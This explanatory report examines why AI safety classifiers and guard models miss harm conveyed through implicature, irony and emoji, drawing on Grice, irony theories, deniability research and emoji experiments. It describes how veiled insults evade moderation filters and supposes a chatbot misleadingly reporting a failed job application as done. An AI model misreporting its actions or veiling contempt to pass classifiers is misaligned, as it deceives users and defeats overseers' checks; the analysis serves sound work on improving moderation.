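# Whether safety classifiers miss harm that AI models convey through emoji, irony and implied meaning

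## What a safety classifier is, and what it means for harm to be implied

A safety classifier is a program that labels or scores a text as harmful or not. Companies that run chatbots use one to check the user's messages, the language model's replies, or both. News sites were already using such programs on readers' comments before chatbots became common, and most research on what classifiers miss still concerns comments written by people. This report examines the concern that classifiers rely on vocabulary and so may miss contempt expressed in polite words, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

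### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest classifiers take only one piece of text. Others take a reply together with the message it answers, and some take the whole dialogue so far. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 systems on *TRACE*, a set of 5,000 model replies for testing classifiers, and gave each system the user's prompt along with the reply.

A safety classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, or a label such as "safe". OpenAI's free moderation service returns both, with an overall yes-or-no flag and then a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories of harm. Whoever runs the chatbot has to choose the score above which a text counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for user prompts, allows for a consumer chatbot and a research environment applying different thresholds to the same scores. Even a classifier that answers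 in words can yield a score. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains that developers can set a threshold on the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its verdict. So when a study reports that a classifier missed something, that result depends on the threshold as well as the classifier.

### The main families

The best-known toxicity scoring service is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also scores attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December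 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate.

Perspective still matters here because many published findings rest on it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models. Perspective scores short texts in isolation and ignores everything after the first 501 characters, which is less than the length of many chatbot replies. The meaning of the score is also unclear. According to documentation that a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that kind of interpretation. They argue that the score measures neither severity nor agreement among readers, and that researchers have often converted it into a toxic or non-toxic label with an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7.

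Some safety classifiers are small models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on posts that people have labelled as toxic or not. What they catch depends heavily on those posts. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, switched from Detoxify to another classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, for implied toxicity, on the ground that Detoxify's training data were mostly explicit.

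**Guard models** are safety classifiers that developers build from a language model and use to screen a chatbot's inputs and replies. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) established the design, and *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several of its successors. The developer's software inserts the user's message, and optionally the reply, into a template that lists the categories of harm. The model then generates either "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply.

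An operator can give **a general language model a written policy** that defines harm and ask the model to apply it. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes moderation as shifting toward this approach because it needs no task-specific training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents something between this approach and a conventional classifier, a reasoning model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow whatever policy the developer supplies. A conventional classifier has to infer the rules from labelled examples, because its training never includes the rules.

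Later sections test whether this last family does best on implied harm, as one might expect. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI reports using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model will assess. If the smaller classifier scores an insult as irrelevant, the reasoning model never assesses it, even if it might have recognized the insult. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone.

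### Explicit and implied harm

Readers can recognise explicit harm from the literal words, but they have to infer implied harm. The usual source for this distinction is *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which calls abuse explicit when it is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", as with slurs, and implicit when sarcasm, ambiguous terms or the absence of hateful words obscure it. One of its examples is a comment praising someone's breathtaking intelligence, posted after a beauty pageant contestant had given a poor answer. Researchers still use this definition; *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) applies it to implied contempt towards women.

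An invented case will serve for the rest of this report. A user asks a chatbot whether to apply for a job, and the chatbot answers:

> I'm sure they could use a laugh 🙂

Every word is harmless and the emoji is smiling. To find the insult, a reader has to work out that "they" are the people hiring, that the application is what would make them laugh, and that it would be funny because the applicant is plainly unqualified. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied message an implicature. If the chatbot had written "You'd be a joke of a candidate", the harm would be explicit.

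The same reply would be kind if the user had asked a different question. If she had written that her old colleagues had had a miserable week, and asked whether to send them a video of her dog failing to catch a biscuit, "I'm sure they could use a laugh 🙂" would be a kind answer. However it is trained, a classifier that takes only the reply as input has to give both cases the same score, so it will either miss the insult or flag the kind answer.

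Whether harm is explicit or implied depends on what the reader already knows. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), a study of abuse during the COVID-19 pandemic, counted a post as explicit if someone could identify it as abusive without any general knowledge about the pandemic. Some of the posts it counted as implicit would have been clearly abusive to a reader who knew the news.

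### Measuring what a classifier misses

*Recall* is the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. A classifier can have high precision and low recall. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested combinations of individually harmless images that become harmful side by side, which is similar to implied meaning in text. Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 87% on these combinations but a recall of 9%, so it was usually right when it flagged something but missed about nine in ten harmful cases.

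*F1* is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Llama Guard 4's F1 on those images is 0.17.

All of these change with the threshold. *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. An audit of commercial services by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, shows why it helps to have both kinds of measure. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated set of mostly implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts. On Civil Comments, a set of longer and more explicit comments by people, it missed 20.9%. But its AUROC on ToxiGen was still 0.83, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. Perspective was ranking much of the implied hate above the harmless material and then leaving it under the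 threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more, at the price of more false alarms. (The two datasets also differ in length and origin, so implication need not account for the whole gap.)

Because harmful text is rare in ordinary use, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 150 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It catches 135 harmful replies and raises about 492 false alarms, so its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is about 22%. An operator who sees that many false alarms will want to raise the threshold for flagging. If implied harm tends to get lower scores than explicit harm, the classifier will stop flagging implied harm first.

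An average can hide all this. Take 1,000 harmful texts, 900 explicit and 100 implied, and a classifier that catches 95% of the first kind and 35% of the second:

| | Texts | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Implied | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 89% |

Only a tenth of the harmful texts imply their harm, but they account for 65 of the 110 misses (59%). The overall recall of 89% looks respectable because these texts are so few.

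The figures are invented, but the mix of explicit and implied harm does vary widely between test sets. In the pandemic study, explicit abuse made up 85% of the abusive posts in one dataset and 8% in another. The same invented classifier would have an overall recall of 86% on the first mix and 40% on the second. An overall score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how much of the harm was implied or, better, report recall on implied harm separately.

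### Why a classifier misses implied harm

A miss on the job example could have three quite different causes.

The classifier may have failed to draw the inference, treating the reply as friendly even though it had the user's question and a policy that forbids belittling people. People usually mean this failure when they call a classifier too literal, and a more capable model might fix it.

A classifier can also miss implied harm because nobody gave it the context. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how much context matters to human readers. One group of people labeled 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages without context, and another group labeled the same comments with the previous comment and the discussion title. One of their examples, "Great argument!", looks like praise unless the reader has seen the previous comment, in which somebody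 calls the other person "inherently stupid". The label changed for 13 of the 250 comments (5.2%). With context, nine became toxic and four became harmless.

The five per cent is a share of all 250 comments, most of which were harmless on any reading. The group that saw the context judged 16 comments toxic, and the group that didn't had judged nine of those 16 harmless. These counts are tiny, and some of the differences may only be due to different people doing the labelling. Still, they suggest that missing context can matter a good deal for harmful comments even if it seldom matters overall. I expect context to matter at least as much for a chatbot's replies, because a reply always responds to something, but Wikipedia comments cannot establish that.

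Giving a classifier the context doesn't always help either. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained classifiers on 20,000 labelled comments, with and without the previous comment, and found no evidence that the context improved them. They suspected that too few of the comments depended on context for the classifiers to learn from. Their classifiers date from 2020, well before guard models. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) followed up with 10,000 posts labelled with and without context, to make context-dependent cases easier to study.

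The remaining possibility is that the policy does not count the reply as harm. Llama Guard 3 has no category for insulting an individual, whereas OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists harassing language towards any target. A guard model that marks the job reply as safe under Llama Guard 3's categories may be applying its rules correctly.

A classifier can score poorly because its definition of harm differs from that of the people who labelled the test, and researchers can easily mistake this for a failure of understanding. The Qwen Team's results indicate the size of the effect. Their largest guard model has a strict setting that treats "controversial" texts as unsafe and a loose one that treats them as safe. On Aegis, a set of user prompts, the strict setting gave an F1 of 0.91 and the loose one 0.76. On ToxicChat, another set of prompts, the strict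 setting gave 0.69 and the loose one 0.83. The model was the same throughout, so the gap between settings on each test reflects how closely each one matched the labellers' definition of harm.

Fairly simple checks can separate the causes. The first is to run the classifier on the reply with and without the user's question and see whether the verdict changes. The second is to replace the sneer with its plain meaning, "your application would be a joke", and run the classifier again. If it passes the plain version too, the policy is the more likely cause. If it flags the plain version but passes the original even when the user's question is included, it failed to infer the implied meaning.

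## Theories of implied meaning and irony

Theories of implied meaning help identify what inference a classifier failed to draw and what information that inference uses. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, and later theorists build on his account or argue with it. In his opening example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker's remark about prison literally means only that the friend has not been there, but the speaker may have implicated that the friend is the sort of person who would steal.

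### The cooperative principle and its tests

Grice thought that hearers get from the first meaning to the second by assuming that a speaker is contributing what the conversation needs at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and filled it in with maxims of four kinds:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and (he was less sure of this one) no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
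- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Speakers often break these maxims, and one who does so quietly may mislead. A speaker can also flout a maxim, which means breaking it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice and has to ask how the remark could still be a contribution. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and writes nothing else. He knows the pupil and knows that the employer wants more than this, so he must be holding back something he would rather not write, namely that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Nothing in the letter is negative, so a reader has to know what such letters normally contain to see the insult.

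A principle of cooperation can explain insults because the hearer has to assume only that the speaker is answering the question, not that the speaker means well. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* (2026), a study of how American voters interpret politicians' statements, points out that implicatures arise even in courtroom examinations, where the two sides are openly opposed.

Grice held that a hearer must be able to work out this kind of implicature. The hearer may grasp it intuitively, but an argument must be available that could replace the intuition. Otherwise the extra meaning belongs to the words themselves, as when "therefore" in "he is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" commits the speaker to a connection between being English and being brave.

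A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "Mary ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left a few, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she ate them all. The insult in the chatbot's reply about the job, "I'm sure they could use a laugh 🙂", can be cancelled too. It would have disappeared if the reply had continued, "Your cover letter had me in stitches, so send it!" No such addition would remove the insult from "You'd be a joke of a candidate". A classifier therefore has to process the whole reply, and one that stops early, as Perspective does, can miss a cancellation as easily as an insult.

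Grice also noticed that most implicatures survive paraphrase, because the hearer reasons from what the speaker said and seldom from the exact wording. For example, "They'd probably enjoy some light relief" is as insulting an answer to the job question as the original. A list of forbidden phrases will therefore not cover every wording that implies the same thing.

### Deriving the insult in the job reply

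According to Grice, a hearer works out what a speaker implies from the meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. The hearer also relies on the fact that both of them share all this and know that they do. For the job reply, the hearer might reason as follows.

1. "They" has nothing to refer to inside the reply. The user asked about applying for a job, and applications go to somebody, so "they" are the people hiring. This step uses the user's question and a little knowledge about jobs.
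2. Taken literally, the reply states that those people would benefit from some amusement. This needs only English, including the idiom "could use".
3. That does not answer the question. The user wanted advice and got a remark about the employers' mood. Here the reader relies on knowing what a request for advice calls for, and on the maxim of Relation.
4. The reader assumes that the reply is an answer all the same. The employers' need for a laugh bears on whether to apply only if the application would provide the laugh. This is the cooperative principle at work.
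5. Employers read applications to judge whether people can do the job, and a hopeless one may strike them as ridiculous. There are other reasons to laugh at an application, such as a witty cover letter, but nothing in the conversation suggests them. The reader needs background knowledge about hiring, and enough of the conversation to rule out the alternatives.
6. The writer could expect the user to get this far and did nothing to stop her. So the reply implicates that she is plainly unqualified. This last step depends on knowledge that both sides share.

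The derivation leaves out the smiling emoji, which is a clue to how the writer is using the sentence, but readers cannot reliably tell from it whether the writer is teasing or sneering.

Only the second step is possible from the reply alone. The fifth is the easiest to overturn. If the user had mentioned several messages earlier that the job was writing sketches for a comedy show and that her friends found her samples hilarious, the same question and reply would be an encouraging exchange. So a classifier that sees only the latest question and the reply could still misjudge this exchange.

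The conclusion in step 6 is also indefinite. The reply might imply that the user lacks the qualifications, that she writes terrible applications, or that she is aiming above herself. Grice held that when several suppositions would each make sense of a remark, the speaker implicates something like "one of these", and the list may have no clear end. Two people labelling the reply could therefore agree that it belittles the user but disagree about how. That agreement is enough for a safety classifier, but a test that required one exact paraphrase would count good answers as errors.

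### Three accounts of irony

The job reply is insulting without being ironic. Its writer could sincerely believe that the people hiring needed a laugh, and the reply would still imply an insult, so a program that looks only for sarcasm might miss the insult. Irony is another way to belittle someone in pleasant words, and theorists disagree about how it works.

Two cases illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a user tells a chatbot that he has deleted the only copy of his thesis while tidying his files, and the chatbot replies "Brilliant tidying." The second comes from *Just saying, just kidding*, Camp's essay on how speakers avoid being held to what they mean. Someone says "How about another small slice of pizza?" to a person who has conspicuously eaten more than their share.

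Grice treated irony as an open breach of the maxim against saying what one believes to be false. In his example, X has just betrayed a man's secret to a business rival, and the man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know this. They can see that he doesn't believe it, so they look for a related claim he could be making, and the most obvious is that X is not a fine friend. "Brilliant tidying" works the same way. To classify the praise as criticism, a detector would have to take into account that losing the only copy of a thesis is a disaster and that the writer knows this.

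The pizza question is harder for him to explain, because a question is neither true nor false and so has no contradictory. One repair is to widen the definition of implicature to include messages that people convey by asking questions, as the philosopher David Braun does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Implicature*). The offer of pizza can then imply a rebuke, but the wider definition does not explain why the rebuke is mocking. Popa-Wyatt (2014) objects more generally that accounts on which the ironist says one thing and means another leave out the scorn or ridicule, which she takes to be the essence of irony.

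Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the use-mention distinction*, proposed instead that an ironist echoes a thought to mock it. The thought may be something a person actually said, or only something a person might have hoped or believed. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, describes the speaker as tacitly dissociating herself from the thought. On this view, "Brilliant tidying" echoes what the user was presumably thinking as he cleared out his folders, and presents it as foolish. The pizza question echoes what a polite host would ask a guest who had eaten too little. The theory covers questions without special difficulty because an ironist can echo an offer as easily as a statement. A detector would need to identify whose thought the writer is echoing. An earlier message sometimes contains that thought, but it may be an unstated hope or rule of manners.

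Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, argued instead that the ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement, talking to listeners who would take the words at face value, and intends the real audience to see through the act. On this account, the chatbot pretends to be someone so simple that they count an empty folder as a success, and whoever asks the pizza question pretends to be a host who has not been watching. A detector would have to recognise that the writer is playing a character and looks down on that character. This is harder with chatbots, because users and operators often ask them to play characters with no mockery intended.

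Wilson notes that people have sometimes considered echo and pretence indistinguishable, and that several theorists have combined them. For detecting harm, the choice between the two matters less than the move away from treating irony as a reversal of literal meaning. A program could catch "Brilliant tidying" by noticing positive words about a bad event. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) suggests that language models could use this kind of sentiment mismatch as one cue. But the pizza question contains no praise, so that cue is weak or absent.

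The echoic account also helps identify the target of the irony. Suppose a user writes that her boss told her she would never finish a report, and that she has just finished it a day early. The chatbot answers "Clearly you're hopeless." The literal words insult the user, but the chatbot is echoing her boss to make fun of him. A classifier that took the words at face value would raise a false alarm, and so might one that recognised the irony but treated all irony as hostile.

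### Why an insinuation can be denied

If the user complained about the job reply, the chatbot's operator could answer that it was a friendly remark about employers liking a sense of humour. Camp describes the general pattern, in which a speaker uses a sentence with a harmless literal meaning to convey a risky message and, when challenged, claims to have meant only the literal meaning and to have been "just saying". In one of her examples, from a 1926 newspaper report, bank robbers in Detroit picked up a cashier on the street and asked whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break up his nice little family. A sarcastic speaker can disown the literal meaning as well, by claiming to have been "just kidding".

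Such denials are possible because the risky message depends on assumptions that the words do not contain. Replacing the fifth step of the job derivation with the assumption that the user is known for her wit turns the reply into a compliment. On Camp's account, a speaker keeps some deniability as long as a reasonable alternative assumption would make the remark at least minimally cooperative. This holds even if everybody present knows that the alternative is false, because the denial is aimed at an imaginary audience that doesn't. To object, the target must put the insult into words herself, and the speaker can then reply that the target was the one who said it.

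This still leaves a puzzle about why anyone bothers with a veil that everyone can see through. In 2008 Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, worked out one answer for a driver who would like to bribe a police officer and doesn't know whether the officer is honest. The crucial assumption is that an honest officer needs more explicit wording before making an arrest than a corrupt one needs before taking the money, since the honest officer must be able to prove the charge. With invented prices and half the officers honest, the driver's costs would be:

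| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100 (ticket) | $100 (ticket) | $100 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 (bribe) | $100 (ticket) | $75 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 (bribe) | $1,000 (arrest) | $525 |

If a share *q* of officers are honest, and a bribe, a ticket and an arrest cost *c₀*, *c₁* and *c₂*, the hint costs *qc₁* + (1 − *q*)*c₀* on average and the open offer costs *qc₂* + (1 − *q*)*c₀*. The hint is cheaper than the open offer whenever an arrest costs more than a ticket and some officers are honest. It is also cheaper than silence if a bribe costs less than a ticket and some officers are corrupt. These results depend on the gap between the officers' thresholds. Pinker and colleagues found that hinting was never the best choice in a version where both kinds of officer reacted identically, with the chance of a reaction rising in proportion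 to directness.

Moderation can produce a similar gap, because an insult can be clear enough for its target to understand but too indirect for a classifier to flag.

A deniable hint can still be clear. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) asked 31 Harvard undergraduates to read scenes involving a bribe, a sexual advance and a threat, each in four wordings, and to estimate how certain the hearer would be of the speaker's intention. For the open bribe, all but one answered 100%. For the thinly veiled bribe, the most common answer and the median were both 99%, so the students clearly thought the hint would be understood. Lee and Pinker conclude that people still treat even the most obvious hint as different in kind from open speech. However, the answer sheet listed 99% and 100% as separate options, which may have encouraged such a neat result.

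Lee and Pinker suggest that even a slight doubt about what a hint means is valuable in itself, because it lets both sides carry on as though nothing had happened. They also suggest that a hint prevents full mutual knowledge, because each side may have understood it without being sure that the other knows this. They expected hints to lose their force when repeated to outsiders, but this prediction failed. In the seduction scene, the students thought that a friend who heard about the remark afterwards would be more certain of the man's intention than the woman who had been there. The other two scenes showed similar trends. This is mildly encouraging for moderation, since a classifier is also an outsider to the conversation, although the friend had presumably heard the circumstances as well as the remark.

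The philosopher Sam Berstler thinks that denials can succeed even when they convince nobody. MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026) illustrates her argument with an employee, Linda, who looks pointedly at a colleague who has leaked information while saying she knows no one there would ever dream of leaking. Everyone understands the accusation, but they let it pass because an open one could start a fight that would damage the whole office, while a veiled one keeps the conflict within limits. If Berstler is right, people sometimes understand an insinuation but leave it unchallenged out of tact, so developers would be wrong to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a reply was harmless.

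### Misleading with a true sentence

Implied meaning also lets people deceive without lying. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, define deception as trying to make someone believe a proposition that one believes to be false. They call it explicit when the sentence itself contains the false proposition, as in ordinary lying, and implicit when the hearer has to infer it. If Bob asks where Jim is and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria, Bob will conclude that Jim may still be there. If Alice also saw Jim leave, she has misled Bob with a true sentence.

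A chatbot with access to a browser could do the same. If a user asks whether it has sent a job application and the submission has failed, it might answer, "I've filled in the form and attached your CV." Checking each statement against the facts would find no error.

Conversely, mock praise such as "Brilliant tidying" is false but deceives nobody, because the writer relies on the reader to notice that it is false. A classifier therefore cannot detect either deception or contempt by checking whether a statement is literally true.

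Courts and ordinary speakers care about the difference between lying and misleading. Camp reports that the US Supreme Court refused in 1973 to count a literally true but unresponsive answer as perjury, reasoning that trained lawyers can spot an evasion and ask again. Most chatbot users assume that a reply answers their question and don't probe it as a lawyer would, so the Court's reason for leniency hardly applies to them.

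Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed attempts to detect deceptive text from its style and found no sign of deception that was consistent across topics. Features that marked deceptive text in one collection failed in another, and some studies disagreed on whether deceivers use "I" more or less than honest writers. Gröndahl and Asokan recommend comparing the claims made in different texts. For the failed application, that would mean comparing the reply with the browser's record of what happened.

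### Whether a model can mean more than it says

The theories described so far assume that whoever produced the words had thoughts about the reader. Grice's definition requires a speaker who thinks the hearer can work out the message, and *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) builds on his claim that most human communication essentially involves expressing and recognising intentions. One could object that a language model has no intentions towards its readers and merely produces likely continuations of a text. On this view, its reply implicates nothing, just as alphabet blocks that fell off a shelf and happened to spell a rude word would insult nobody. A classifier that passes the job reply would therefore not have missed an insult.

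The premise about intentions is disputable because it depends on what counts as an intention. If an intention is just an internal state that steers behaviour towards some effect, a model trained to please its readers might have something like one. It is much harder to argue that a model has intentions if they require beliefs about what the reader will think the writer thinks. Skill with implied meaning does not settle the question. Hu and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions about what characters in short stories meant, and concluded that this skill can emerge without any explicitly constructed representation of mental states. An objector could cite that result, since it suggests that a model could handle insinuations competently without intending anything by them.

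The more promising reply is to accept the premise but deny that it matters here. Harm may depend on what a reasonable reader infers, whatever the writer intended. Camp says that ordinary conversation and the law both work roughly this way. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that nobody can hold a speaker responsible for an insinuation, because the speaker can always lie about her intentions. Camp responds that if every reasonable interpretation of a remark has the same objectionable consequence, the speaker is answerable for it. This also applies to the job reply, which is vague but belittles the user on every possible reading.

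In one of her legal cases, from 2014, a Michigan court found that a ":P" emoticon made it plain that a comment was a joke, so no reasonable reader could take it as defamatory. But in another, from 1997, a Florida court disqualified a trial judge over a remark he may well have meant as a joke, because the standard was the remark's reasonable effect on the party concerned, not his intent. Elder and Haugh (2023) likewise hold that, in conversation generally, a speaker's intentions alone do not determine which responses are warranted.

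A user can reasonably look for the relevance of a chatbot's reply, as she would with a person's, because developers train chatbots to answer questions and people use them because they usually do. The fourth step of the derivation assumed that the reply was an answer. If the user knew that the chatbot was broken and printing lines at random, she would have no reason to assume this, and the reply would not imply an insult, just as the alphabet blocks do not.

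The objector can fairly reply that this shows less than it seems to, because Camp's standard still involves a speaker, if only an imaginary one. The standard is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words. Camp adds that legal liability arguably requires the speaker to have known that harm would follow. A reasonable reading might therefore show what the job reply conveys to the user without settling whether anyone has wronged her.

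Sometimes a person supplies the missing intention. If a user asks for a birthday message that will quietly humiliate a colleague, and then sends it, the user is the speaker and the model is more like a ghostwriter. An operator who instructs a chatbot to sneer at its customers also has the relevant intention, even without foreseeing each remark. These cases satisfy even a strict reading of Grice, but they do not cover sneers that no user or operator asked for.

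The objection is a good reason to be cautious about blame and about claims that a model "meant" to insult someone. It doesn't justify letting the reply through, because the user draws the same conclusion from the same words whichever theory of machine intention is correct. Veiled insults can also reach users without the model planning to disguise them. If a model produced insults of every kind by accident, and a filter removed only the open ones, the insults that reached users would be veiled.

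The objection also weakens the excuse "I was only joking". *Communication and deniability*, which reports experiments on how people react to denials, observes that speakers can always claim privileged access to their own past intentions. A chatbot can easily generate this excuse when a user confronts it about the job reply. But if it had no intentions, it has no privileged access to them, and its denial is just more output. Anyone who accepts the objection therefore cannot consistently take the chatbot's word that it meant well.

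### What a detector needs to know

Much of the information in these derivations exists somewhere in a chatbot's software. The user's question and the earlier messages are in the dialogue. The operator's instructions may show that the chatbot is playing a character, and a log may show whether an application was actually sent. A large language model may have learned from its training text what employers laugh at or what a reference letter normally contains. Other facts, such as whether the user and the chatbot have been trading jokes for weeks, may be in an old conversation that nobody passes to the classifier, and some facts are not recorded anywhere.

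A classifier that has the deciding fact does not have to reason through six steps, since Grice required only that an argument could replace the hearer's intuition. It might instead reach the right verdict by a shortcut learned from similar examples. Theory cannot predict how often such shortcuts work or how often chatbots produce replies that call for them, so experiments are needed to measure both. They should first establish how consistently human readers understand such messages.

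## Experiments on how readers take emoji and other tone markers

A tone marker is an emoji, emoticon, punctuation mark or tag that shows how a text is meant. In 1982 the computer scientist Scott Fahlman proposed the typed smiley :-) so that people on a university discussion forum could show when they were joking. Tone markers are the most visible clue to irony in writing, and a classifier receives them along with the words. How much they can help the classifier depends partly on whether human readers agree on what they mean.

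### What a marker does to a sentence

The word "emoticon" suggests a picture of an emotion. Dresner and Herring, in *Emoticons and Illocutionary Force*, argue that this is often misleading. People who write a sentence also do something with it, such as asserting, requesting or complaining, and philosophers call this its illocutionary force. Dresner and Herring think that emoticons often indicate this force, and they distinguish three functions:

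- Showing an emotion. A student tells his professor that he has found a place to stay at a conference and adds a smile, because he is happy about it.
- Showing something other than an emotion that people also show with their faces. Someone on an academic mailing list writes "Paging Mr. McLuhan.... ;)", a mock summons to a media scholar who is dead. People wink when they joke, whatever mood they are in.
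- Marking the force of a sentence when no facial expression corresponds to it. A woman on a support forum for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, describes her crying and low mood and ends with a smile. She is clearly not happy. Dresner and Herring suggest that the smile turns a complaint into a plain report of how she is.

A smile that can turn a complaint into a report might also turn an insult into a tease, though Dresner and Herring say that no emoticon has a single fixed force. They treat whether the woman's smile had the intended effect on her readers as a separate question. Their examples come from Herring's archive, and they make no claim about how common each use is. On their account, the smile in the chatbot's reply about the job, "I'm sure they could use a laugh 🙂", could express goodwill, mark a tease, or pass off a put-down as a casual remark.

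*Emoji and Illocutionarity* (Herring and Ge-Stadnyk, 2023) extends the account to emoji, which can also replace a sentence or act something out. In one example, a person texts to ask whether the other has just broken up with them, and the other replies with a thumbs up, a face in sunglasses and another thumbs up. In another, a beauty influencer uses emoji in a tweet to present a lipstick to her followers. The reply about the break-up has no words for a classifier to assess, and its emoji would look cheerful to anyone who had not read the question.

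### Whether a wink marks sarcasm

In *The impacts of emoticons on message interpretation in computer-mediated communication* (2001), Walther and D’Addario gave 226 participants e-mails containing a positive or negative remark followed by a smile, a frown, a wink or nothing. Participants associated the wink with sarcasm in 85% of cases, yet they did not find a positive remark with a wink significantly more sarcastic than one with another emoticon or none. People can evidently know what a symbol conventionally means and still give it little weight. The words mostly outweighed the emoticons, although a negative element in either made the interpretation more negative.

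Derks, Bos and von Grumbkow (2008) came to a different conclusion in *Emoticons and Online Message Interpretation*, a study of 105 secondary school students. Emoticons made messages more intense, and a mismatch between the words and the emoticon could convey sarcasm. The students also found messages with a wink significantly more sarcastic than those without.

Some of the disagreement may come from how much context the reader has. In *Sarcasm and emoticons*, Filik, Țurcan and colleagues (2015) ran one experiment in which the context left the meaning ambiguous and another in which it made the meaning clear. In the ambiguous experiment, 48 students read 36 short text conversations. In one, a person says they have no idea how their presentation went, and a friend replies "I thought it was so interesting", followed by a full stop, an ellipsis or a wink. On a sarcasm scale from 1 to 7, the researchers'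 fitted model gave estimated scores for positive comments like this of about 1.9 with a full stop, 4.1 with an ellipsis and 5.0 with a wink. In the clear experiment, with 144 other students, the wink made no difference to comments that were already sarcastic, and sarcastic criticism scored about 7 out of 8 with or without it.

A wink therefore seems to matter most when readers lack context, and a classifier that receives only the reply lacks it too. But the researchers asked these students after every message how ironic or sarcastic it was, which gave them a hint. Weissman and Tanner (2018), in *A strong wink between verbal and emoji-based irony*, recorded brain responses to sentences in which a wink emoji was the only clue to irony. A high proportion of participants showed no evidence of an ironic interpretation and may have taken the words literally. For a second experiment, Weissman and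 Tanner kept the sentences but mentioned sarcasm in the instructions to draw out more ironic readings. Chatbot users get no such hint, so the rating experiments probably overstate how often a user would notice a veiled insult.

Readers also use a clash between words and emoji to recognise irony. Bettelli and Panzeri (2023), in *Irony is easy to understand*, showed 156 Italian adults WhatsApp messages followed by an emoji that either fitted the comment or clashed with it. Participants rated praise or criticism as more ironic when the emoji clashed. They recognised ironic criticism (positive words with a clashing emoji) more easily than ironic compliments (negative words with a clashing emoji). A classifier could use this clash too, but it would miss the job reply, where the words and emoji are both friendly and the clash is between the reply and the user's question.

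### What writers use, and what they think readers notice

Thompson and Filik, in *Sarcasm in written communication*, asked people to produce tone markers rather than interpret them. In their first study, 51 people received text conversations with a friend and had to make the last comment clearly sincere or clearly sarcastic without changing its words. The estimated chance that they would add an emoticon was 88% for a sarcastic comment and 51% for a sincere one. Another 113 people wrote the last comment themselves, so they could have made their meaning clear in words. They still used emoticons in 51% of their sarcastic comments, compared with 18% of their sincere ones.

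People used winks and tongue faces such as :p almost exclusively in sarcasm. When they could not change the words, they added a plain smile to 81% of sincere praise but 8% of sarcastic criticism. If chatbots used these faces the same way, the smile in the job reply would be evidence that the reply was sincere.

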